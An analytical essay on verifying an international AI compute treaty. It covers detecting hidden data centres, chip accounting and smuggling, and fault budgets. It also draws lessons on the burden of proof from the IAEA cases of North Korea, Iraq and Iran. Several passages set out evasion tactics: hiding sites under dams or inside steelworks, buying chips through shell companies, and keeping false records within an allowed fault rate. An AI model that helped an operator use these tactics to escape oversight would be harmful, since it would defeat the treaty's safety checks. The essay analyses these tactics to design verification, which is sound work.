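An operator could follow the rules at a declared site and do the forbidden work at an undeclared one, where the verifier has no meters, taps or cameras. To find the undeclared site, the verifier has to start from signs visible outside it or from chips missing from the global count.

An undeclared site has no baseline, no commitments and no log that an auditor could trust. The verifier can cross-check outside signals, ask the state for an explanation and then request a visit. Inspectors who get in can quickly tell whether the building contains accelerators and may be able to trace the buyers from serial numbers, but they will find it much harder to learn what the chips computed.

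### How large a hidden site would look

A site's visibility depends largely on its size, and power is the simplest measure of size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each being the computing power of one H100. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. Actual H100s need more, about 1.4 kilowatts each. A hidden copy of the example site would therefore draw 110 to 140 megawatts, while a site with 1,000 accelerators would draw little more than one megawatt, about as much as a hospital.

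No published trial appears to have measured the smallest site each signal can reveal, so the sizes in this table are rough judgements based on those power figures.

| Signal | Smallest site it might reveal | Innocent explanation | What inspectors could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | 10,000 accelerators above ground | Ordinary data centre, cold store, factory | Whether the racks hold accelerators |
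| Electricity use | 1,000 with their own grid connection; perhaps 100,000 inside a steelworks | Cryptocurrency mine, smelter | Which machines use the power |
| Sales and customs records | One server | Reseller, store of spare parts | Whether the shipped chips are there |
| Chip-location checks | One chip | Chip that is broken, switched off or offline | Whether the chip is where its owner says |
| Purchases of cooling and power equipment | 10,000 accelerators | Battery factory, ordinary data centre | What the equipment serves |
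| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Any size, if enough people know | Secret work that has nothing to do with AI | Whether the room exists and what is in it |

### Images, heat and electricity

Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across. Wasil and colleagues think satellite images could reveal specialised cooling units and equipment deliveries, and that infrared images could reveal the heat a data centre gives off. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. According to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, researchers at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, map American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. Their work suggests that large sites can be found, although public permits would probably not be available for a site that a state wanted to hide.

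The state could also put the site underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. The plan *AI 2040* considers such a case, a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, and predicts that the programme would fail, according to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*. A dam is still a good hiding place, because the programme's power use and heat would be small relative to the dam and the river. A programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would use about 560 megawatts, or 2.5 per cent of the capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam, and its heat would warm the Yangtze by about a hundredth of a degree.

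A verifier might get electricity data from the grid operator, from its own devices or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, through espionage. The data is most useful where a building has its own connection and no obvious reason to use much power. But a steelworks that draws 300 megawatts could shut one furnace and give the power to accelerators without changing its total. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest sites to distinguish from AI data centers from the outside, because they are also full of computers that run day and night. If the machines were bitcoin miners, an inspector could rule out AI training in minutes, because their chips can't do it.

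### Sales, shipments and location

Chips are easiest to count where they are made. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most of the world's supply, but a factory's records may not show who ends up with the chips. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy from TSMC more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips.

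Customs records have the same weakness. CNAS (2025), another think tank, cites reports of sellers who used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Investigators can still find small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments held about 450 chips, a tiny part of the trade if the smuggling estimates discussed below are roughly correct.

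A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that a chip has left the country, but not that someone has moved it across town. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may simply be broken or offline. If that were true of one chip in 200 at any time, a stock of 20 million would include 100,000 chips that failed to reply for innocent reasons.

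Cooling and power equipment is a weaker clue because many other buildings need it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these with customs data. Banks could also flag unusual purchases of large transformers and chillers, but a state that makes its own equipment would have no foreign purchases to flag.

Signals are more useful in combination. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings that each draw more than ten megawatts, and five of them hide AI sites. If infrared images flag 80 per cent of the hidden sites and 5 per cent of the other buildings, the verifier has about 254 suspects, of which four are real. If suspicious purchases then turn up at half the hidden sites and 1 per cent of the innocent ones, about two real sites and two or three innocent ones remain. About half the remaining suspects are real, which is enough to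 justify visiting them, but the two checks have missed three of the five hidden sites.

### People who know

A hidden site needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people, and satellite images are only a supplement. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

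The more people work at an undeclared site, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the verifier would have a 39 per cent chance of hearing about it with a staff of 50, and a 99 per cent chance with a staff of 500. If fear or loyalty cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, those figures would fall to 5 and 39 per cent. A project that leaves much of its programming to AI agents would need fewer people.

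Money and protection can raise those chances. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal support and rewards. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An AI verifier would have to do more for a witness in an authoritarian state, who might need to leave the country with their family before any inspection began.

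Intelligence agencies can look for a site without the other state's consent, but their evidence is hard for third parties to check. An agency may also refuse to share it for fear of exposing a source. These problems didn't stop the United States, Britain and France from announcing in September 2009 that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had admitted the plant's existence to the IAEA a few days earlier, and inspectors visited it the next month. The inspectors knew the plant's exact location, and nobody could move the building, but servers might be removed from a data hall before inspectors arrived.

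### Counting the world's chips

Chip accounting can suggest that a hidden stock exists before anyone knows where it is. The verifier starts with all the chips made and subtracts those it can account for. The total below is Epoch AI's estimate of chips sold by the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, and the other figures are invented.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made and sold | 20,000,000 |
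| Installed at declared sites | 15,400,000 |
| In warehouses or awaiting installation | 4,000,000 |
| Documented losses, such as scrapped chips | 300,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

The entry for uninstalled chips has to be large. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the time, because installation takes months. A verifier who counted only running chips would have found a gap of 20 to 40 per cent even if nobody had hidden any.

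The remaining 300,000 chips could be a hidden stock or a mistake. Suppose each of the first three entries is typically off by 1 per cent and the losses, which are harder to document, by 50 per cent. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the result is also about 300,000, so the real number of hidden chips could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 900,000. An owner could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrap, so inspectors could require owners to destroy old chips in front of them or hand over the part with the serial number.

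Even a fixed percentage error becomes more serious as production grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last two rows of this table are based on the assumption that sales keep growing at that rate.

| End of year | World stock, in H100-equivalents | 1% of the stock | Time for that 1% to complete a 10²⁶-operation run at full theoretical speed |
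|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 million | 70,000 | 17 days |
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 6 days |
| 2026 | 53 million | 530,000 | 2 days |
| 2027 | 137 million | 1.4 million | 21 hours |

Recent production is consistent with rapid growth. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s. One per cent of that quarter's shipments would equal 20,000 H100s.

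Outside estimates are far too rough to reveal a 1 per cent gap. In most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end is about twice the lower end, and the database makes no explicit allowance for retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a range of 356,000 to 501,000 for the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023, a difference of 145,000 chips, which is more than the whole example site holds.

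Chip makers' own records should be much better, because they can list every chip by serial number. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, can only approximately measure plutonium dissolved in a tank. A register of serial numbers could in theory bring the error in counting new chips close to zero. Owners would have to report resales and repairs, and the verifier would need to check samples in person.

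Ownership of AI chips is concentrated enough to make a register practical for most of the stock. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29 per cent, nearly six million H100-equivalents, had many more owners. If a register had started at the end of 2025 and covered only new chips, the older chips would make up about 15 per cent of the stock projected for the end of 2027. That would still be 20 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had worn out.

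A gap between the number of chips a company has imported and the number found at its sites can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, the data-centre operator that Nvidia stopped supplying, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so could be in storage, with another owner or in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

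### How much computing could stay hidden

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement between the United States and China that would let each verify what the other was doing. Rodriguez and Cox report in a summary of the plan that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. The other 1 per cent includes university clusters and small companies, so it isn't necessarily hidden, but at the end of 2025 it would have been equivalent to two example sites.

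A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, quotes an estimate that 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing would be deliberately hidden, with 80 per cent confidence. The often-cited 0.1 per cent is therefore the optimistic end of the range. If the range leaves equal chances on either side, there is only about a one in ten chance, on this estimate, that the hidden share would be below 0.1 per cent.

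The range also depends on the assumptions that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The figure is the amount China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It comes from a model built on the authors' judgement, and members of the team had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

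The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. That would be 0.75 per cent of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029, but nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the share or the absolute amount of computing matters more. The authors emphasise the share. A covert project would progress slowly with so little computing, and the plan limits new training methods more strictly than new chips because methods, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project. The reader who quoted the range asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. If a dangerous model needs a fixed amount of computing, a small share of a very large stock may be enough, and better methods would reduce the amount needed.

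A project of that size would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, so it would be hard to keep in one place. Splitting it among 17 sites of 100 megawatts would make each one less conspicuous but would give the verifier more sites to find. If each site independently had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that at least one would be discovered is 83 per cent.

Evidence from smuggling casts doubt on the optimistic end of the range. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, and even the low estimate is slightly above the top of the range in *AI 2040*.

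Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first, based on indictments and press reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, gives a median of about 530,000. The second, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gives about 700,000. The two methods rely partly on the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The first method also requires a guess about how much diversion becomes public. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

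Chips smuggled into China can be sold there legally, and the government could declare them if it joined an agreement. Chip makers and customs officers would presumably also check more carefully under a treaty than they did in 2024. The smuggling figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips a treaty would miss, but they show that makers can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips under existing controls. A hidden Chinese project could also use chips made in China, which export records don't cover.

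The hidden share also limits what stricter checks at declared sites can achieve. If 1 per cent of the world's computing is hidden and checks slow forbidden training at declared sites by a factor of 100, declared and hidden sites have about the same capacity for such training. Beyond that point, the verifier would gain more from looking for hidden sites than from making the checks stricter.

### The right to visit any suspected place

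States can prepare a declared site for visits by covering screens and agreeing on routes. A suspected site could be almost any building with enough power, including an air base or an intelligence agency's headquarters. A right to visit any suspected site would therefore be close to a right to enter any building in the country, and a rival could use it to look at things unrelated to AI.

The accused state also has little to gain from admitting inspectors if it is innocent. If they find only radar equipment, they have still learned a military secret, and the accuser can claim that the chips were moved the night before or are at another site nearby. The accuser also has a reason to hesitate, because asking to inspect a particular basement may reveal its informant. Such fears can delay inspections even when inspectors have strong legal powers. Iraq resisted visits to eight presidential sites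 until February 1998, when the United Nations agreed that diplomats would accompany the inspectors.

The nearest precedent for a limited version of this right is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that about 140 states have put into force. The IAEA wrote it after the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme that routine inspections had missed. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on declared nuclear material, but the protocol also requires states to report related activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit the sites involved.

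The IAEA has only a limited right to inspect places a state hasn't reported. It can name any location where it needs to resolve a question or an inconsistency, but normally has to let the state explain first. Inspectors may then take environmental samples, for example by wiping dust from surfaces. If the samples don't settle the question, they may look around and measure radiation. A state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighbouring places or by other means. The protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking states' reports "mechanistically or systematically", so it doesn't allow random visits.

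Even this right can take months to use. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran, which was applying the protocol provisionally. Iran refused until late August, after the agency's board had called on it to cooperate. Samples from both places still contained uranium particles many years after the suspected work. Computing leaves no such residue, so after eight months inspectors might find only an empty hall with heavy power cables and large cooling pipes. That would be suspicious but would not prove what had been there.

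The states that matter most for AI have also kept their most sensitive sites closed to inspectors. The American version of the protocol lets the government exclude locations of direct significance to national security. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement would exempt from inspection the places where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

An AI agreement could copy the protocol's limited first look. Inspectors could begin by measuring the electricity that enters a suspected base, without passing the fence. If the base drew five megawatts, it could run at most about 4,500 H100-equivalents, and the verifier could decide whether so few were worth a dispute. The measurement would miss power from a generator inside the fence, so the inspectors would also need to watch for fuel deliveries and exhaust heat.

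## Deciding whether a finding is a breach

At both declared and suspected sites, inspectors gather facts, such as a missing chip or a record that fails its replay. Someone then has to decide whether those facts amount to a violation.

A failed replay can look the same whether it comes from cheating, a hardware fault or a bug in the auditors' software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

The verifier has to excuse some mismatches and punish others. If the operator could explain away nine findings out of ten, the 85 per cent detection rate of the three checks described earlier would give only an 8.5 per cent chance of a penalty. That would deter the operator only if the penalty were nearly 11 times its gain from cheating. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, an honest site with ten faults a month would face 120 accusations a year.

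### Finding the cause

Cankaya's proposed trials would give the two sides a list of known faults, with the usual rate of each and a test that confirms its cause. The trials have to be fairly long, because a rate based on 100 faults is uncertain by about 20 per cent either way, and a site with ten faults a month takes ten months to produce 100.

When a mismatch occurs, the auditors repeat the computation on machines with independently made hardware and software.

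| Result of the repeat tests | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same audit machine now gives the recorded answer | A passing fault in the audit machine |
| Only machines with one kind of software disagree with the record | A bug in that software |
| All the machines agree with each other but not with the record | A fault in the operator's chip, a wrong setting in the log, or a false record |

If none of the machines reproduces the recorded answer, the auditors can try other settings. They may find, for example, that a larger batch size reproduces it exactly. That explains the mismatch but doesn't show whether the operator made a clerical error or was hiding an extra prompt in the batch.

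Auditors can also give the suspect chip different work. If the faults continue on that chip, the hardware is probably the cause. If they stop and then appear on other chips running the same customer's jobs, the auditors should investigate the customer.

An operator who knows the catalogue could make false records resemble bit flips. But real bit flips should affect all kinds of work roughly in proportion to the chip time each uses, so the operator would also have to spread its false records across the site in the same proportions. Repeat tests don't help with a missing record, because the auditors have nothing to repeat.

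### A budget for unexplained faults

Some faults will remain unexplained, so Cankaya wants an agreed maximum rate. The limit also protects the operator's secrets. At one bit per deliberate fault, ten faults a month would give a dishonest verifier only 15 bytes a year.

Suppose the example site may have an average of ten unexplained faults a month, which is what honest sites had in trials, and one month it reports 18. If faults occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

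chance of exactly k faults = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ ÷ k!

For an honest site that averages ten faults a month, the chances of 0 to 17 faults add up to 98.6 per cent, so the chance of 18 or more is 1.4 per cent, or about one month in 70. Among 100 such sites, one or two on average would report 18 or more each month. An honest site would also exceed ten faults in 42 per cent of months, so the verifier needs an action level above the average, such as 18, to trigger an investigation.

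The 1.4 per cent is the chance of so many faults if nothing at the site has changed, not the chance that the operator is innocent. Many things other than cheating can change. Suppose the verifier had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the operator would start cheating that month, and a 10 per cent chance of an innocent change, such as a faulty software update. If either would add about eight faults, a count of 18 raises the chance of cheating to only about 6 per cent. The chance of an innocent change rises to 56 per cent, and there is a 38 per cent chance that nothing changed and the count was high by chance.

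Faults may also come in clusters. If each failing part caused three faults instead of one, and the monthly average stayed at ten, an honest site would report 18 or more in about one month in eight.

The count is therefore a reason to find out where the faults occurred. If 12 of the 18 came from one rack that received new software that month, the operator can restore the old version while the auditors check whether the faults stop. If the faults came from unrelated racks that all served one customer, the auditors should replay far more of that customer's work.

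### The patient cheat

A cheat could keep its violations within the budget, just as it could hide them among the false alarms of Cankaya's inspector agents.

The best reply is to make the budget so small that nothing important fits inside it. If every false record that the auditors check causes a fault, the most an operator can hide is:

hidden operations per month = faults allowed ÷ share of computations checked × operations in each computation

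In the earlier replay example, the auditors check one computation in 1,000, and each computation is one second of work by one accelerator, or about 10¹⁵ operations on an H100. Even if all ten faults were violations, that would imply about 10,000 violations among all the computations, so the operator could hide about 10¹⁹ operations a month. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take a million months.

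If the auditors instead checked one whole job in 1,000, the same ten faults could hide 10,000 average jobs a month, enough for the operator to finish the run in about five weeks.

An operator who sees every audit result could also stop cheating for the rest of the month whenever its fault count approached 18. The verifier can catch this by adding up the faults over a year. An honest site would average 120 faults a year, and one that added four false records a month would average 168. With an action level of 150, the verifier would catch the cheating site more than 90 per cent of the time, and an honest site would reach that level about once in two centuries, provided its normal fault rate was steady.

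The reply works much less well for rules about what a model is used for. Inference can be repeated exactly, so unexplained mismatches should be rare, but an AI agent judging whether a conversation served a forbidden purpose will make many more mistakes. If agents read 8.6 million records a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, they will produce 860 false flags. Ten real violations would raise the total by about 1 per cent, and a change in what customers ask about might raise it by as much. If only one record in 1,000 is checked, those ten flags would represent 10,000 forbidden computations a day, which could be enough to help design a weapon, though far too few to matter for training a model.

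### Three grades and the burden of proof

Some investigations will establish neither error nor malice, so an agreement also needs a grade for unresolved cases.

| Grade | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | A repeat test confirms an innocent cause | The operator repairs the fault; the cause goes into the catalogue |
| Unresolved | The anomaly is real, but nobody has shown its cause | It counts against the budget; the auditors check more records and set a deadline |
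| Breach | The evidence rules out innocent causes, or the operator has broken a duty such as giving access | The agreed penalty |

The IAEA made a similar distinction in the North Korean case described earlier. The country had declared that it separated plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990, but samples of the plutonium and the waste did not match that history or each other. Inspectors also visited a building that appeared to have one storey and later learned of an underground level, which North Korea refused to let them see because the site was military.

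In April 1993, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach because it had refused access. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the board separately found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The board did not claim that North Korea had diverted any plutonium, which nobody had proved.

That separation suggests a rule on the burden of proof for AI. The verifier must first show that an anomaly is real by repeating the test. The operator must then account for whatever it agreed to keep, such as records, chips and seals, and failing to do so is a breach in itself. But the verifier must separately prove any claim that the operator trained a forbidden model.

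The penalty for lost records has to depend on how much the loss could conceal. One missing record may be the result of a broken disk and can count against the budget. If all of a week's records from 1,000 accelerators are missing, the penalty should be as large as the one for forbidden training, because otherwise a cheat would delete the evidence.

A case can't stay unresolved indefinitely. Daley points out that if a verifier detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the finding comes too late to serve as a warning. He recommends consequences that increase in steps, such as closer inspection and then suspending the parties' access to each other's markets. The operator should also have to keep the disputed records past their normal expiry date.

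The IAEA never resolved North Korea's case. According to its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the country unloaded its reactor in May 1994 in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the plants, but 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key questions. When North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, the agency had still not verified the country's original declaration.

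### Iraq: treating an open question as a breach

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq destroyed some of its stocks on its own that summer and later could not provide adequate evidence that it had. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002.

By 14 February 2003, UN inspectors led by Blix had made more than 400 inspections without notice at over 300 sites in Iraq. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, reported that they had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a few empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared. However, an Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned against assuming that the agent existed, though he did not rule it out.

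Blix's inspectors did establish one breach. The rule limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 kilometres, and experts from several countries agreed unanimously, using Iraq's own data, that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther. The inspectors had no such measurement for the missing stocks. Iraqi officials suggested analysing the ground where they had poured out anthrax and ingredients for nerve agent, but Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still work out the quantities.

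Iraq carried the burden of proof. Blix told the Council that finding the evidence was not the inspectors' task, and the American ambassador, John Negroponte, had made the same argument in January, according to UN News' *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors* (2003). It was reasonable to require Iraq to produce records and witnesses, but its failure to do so was weak evidence that the weapons existed. Suppose Iraq had a 90 per cent chance of failing if it had hidden the weapons, and an 80 per cent chance if it had destroyed them without good records. The failure would then multiply the odds of hidden weapons by only about 1.1.

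American intelligence agencies drew a much stronger conclusion in October 2002, assessing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the search that followed found no stockpile of biological agent, no substantial chemical stockpile and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

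The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into the failure, explains that the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to be deceived again. Over time, a reasonable suspicion became a presumption, and analysts "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

Most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts described this as a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that almost no evidence could have disproved the analysts' theory. An AI verifier would make the same mistake if it took a failed replay as proof of cheating and a successful one as proof that the operator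 had learned to fool the replay.

### Iran: leaving a breach unresolved

The opposite error is to leave an anomaly unresolved for years, as the IAEA's board did with Iran. After inspectors detected man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, the board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate.

The IAEA's board finally found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, in its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By then, the agency had concluded that three undeclared sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them until 2018, then moved it, and the agency didn't know where. The board cited Iran's cleaning of sites and its failure since 2019 to give technically credible explanations. As with North Korea, the board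 also found separately that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons.

Even then, the board's members disagreed. UN Geneva (2025) reports that 19 voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. It adds that Iran reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. The board also put off deciding when to send the formal report on the breach to the UN Security Council.

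Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. The vote can hardly have been the main cause, since an attack on that scale takes long preparation. But the inspectors lost access to the evidence. Associated Press (2026) reported in September that Iran had not let them into the damaged nuclear sites since the strikes. That month, 15 months after finding the breach, the board was considering a draft resolution to report the agency's concerns to the Security Council.

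A deadline might not have changed Iran's behaviour, but the board would have had to choose a response while inspectors could still visit the sites. Six years would be long enough for a forbidden AI model to become obsolete.

### How much doubt to tolerate

A government that waits for certainty risks the error made with Iran, and one that acts on suspicion risks the error made with Iraq. The right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let P be the chance of a breach, F the harm from responding when the operator is innocent, and M the harm from failing to respond to a real breach. Responding is worthwhile if:

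P × M > (1 − P) × F, which is the same as P > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose M is 100. Extra audits that cause an innocent operator a loss of 1 unit are worthwhile if the chance of a breach exceeds about 1 per cent. Sabotaging the data centre, which causes a loss of 50, is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 33 per cent. The 18 faults in the earlier example, with a 6 per cent chance of cheating, would justify the audits but not the sabotage.

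Panda and his co-author James McKeon warn AI verifiers against worst-case thinking and planning. They observe that the more serious a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for governments to put the worst scenarios out of mind. Under the formula, a government that believes one missed breach could lead to catastrophe and sets M at 10,000 would consider sabotage worthwhile at a 0.5 per cent chance of cheating, so an ordinary run of bad luck could start a conflict.

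It would be better to give that government a less drastic way to prevent the harm than to tell it to worry less. Telling it to worry less is unlikely to work, and some AI researchers do think the harm could be that great. If pausing the suspicious machines would stop a forbidden run, sabotaging them would do more damage without making anyone safer.

Engineers can measure how many faults an honest site has and calculate what a cheat could hide among them, but a country must still decide how much hidden computing to accept and how large a chance of missing it. Daley calls this a political choice, as it was in 1963 when negotiators argued over whether to have three inspections or seven. He expects disputes over the size of undeclared run the system must detect, and over how reliably and how soon it must do so.

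Opponents of an agreement can exploit these questions. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Daley recommends testing such objections against threats that both sides specified in advance, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could handle tests too sensitive to publish.

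Leaders may also explain away clear evidence. Critics of the plan *AI 2040* point out that in several of its hypothetical failures, the monitoring works but people misjudge the results. In these scenarios, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials underestimate a risk because they want their own project to succeed. Even if penalties make deliberate cheating unprofitable, officials can still believe a convenient explanation.

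An agreement could make it harder to dismiss inconvenient findings by separating the technical judgement from the political one. The verifier's staff would grade each anomaly as explained or unresolved and publish the grade. Governments would decide whether an unresolved case was a breach and how to respond, but could not change the grade. Before each important test, both sides would also sign a statement of which results would count for and against cheating. An official who later dismissed a failed test, or an accuser who dismissed a passed one, would have to contradict that statement.
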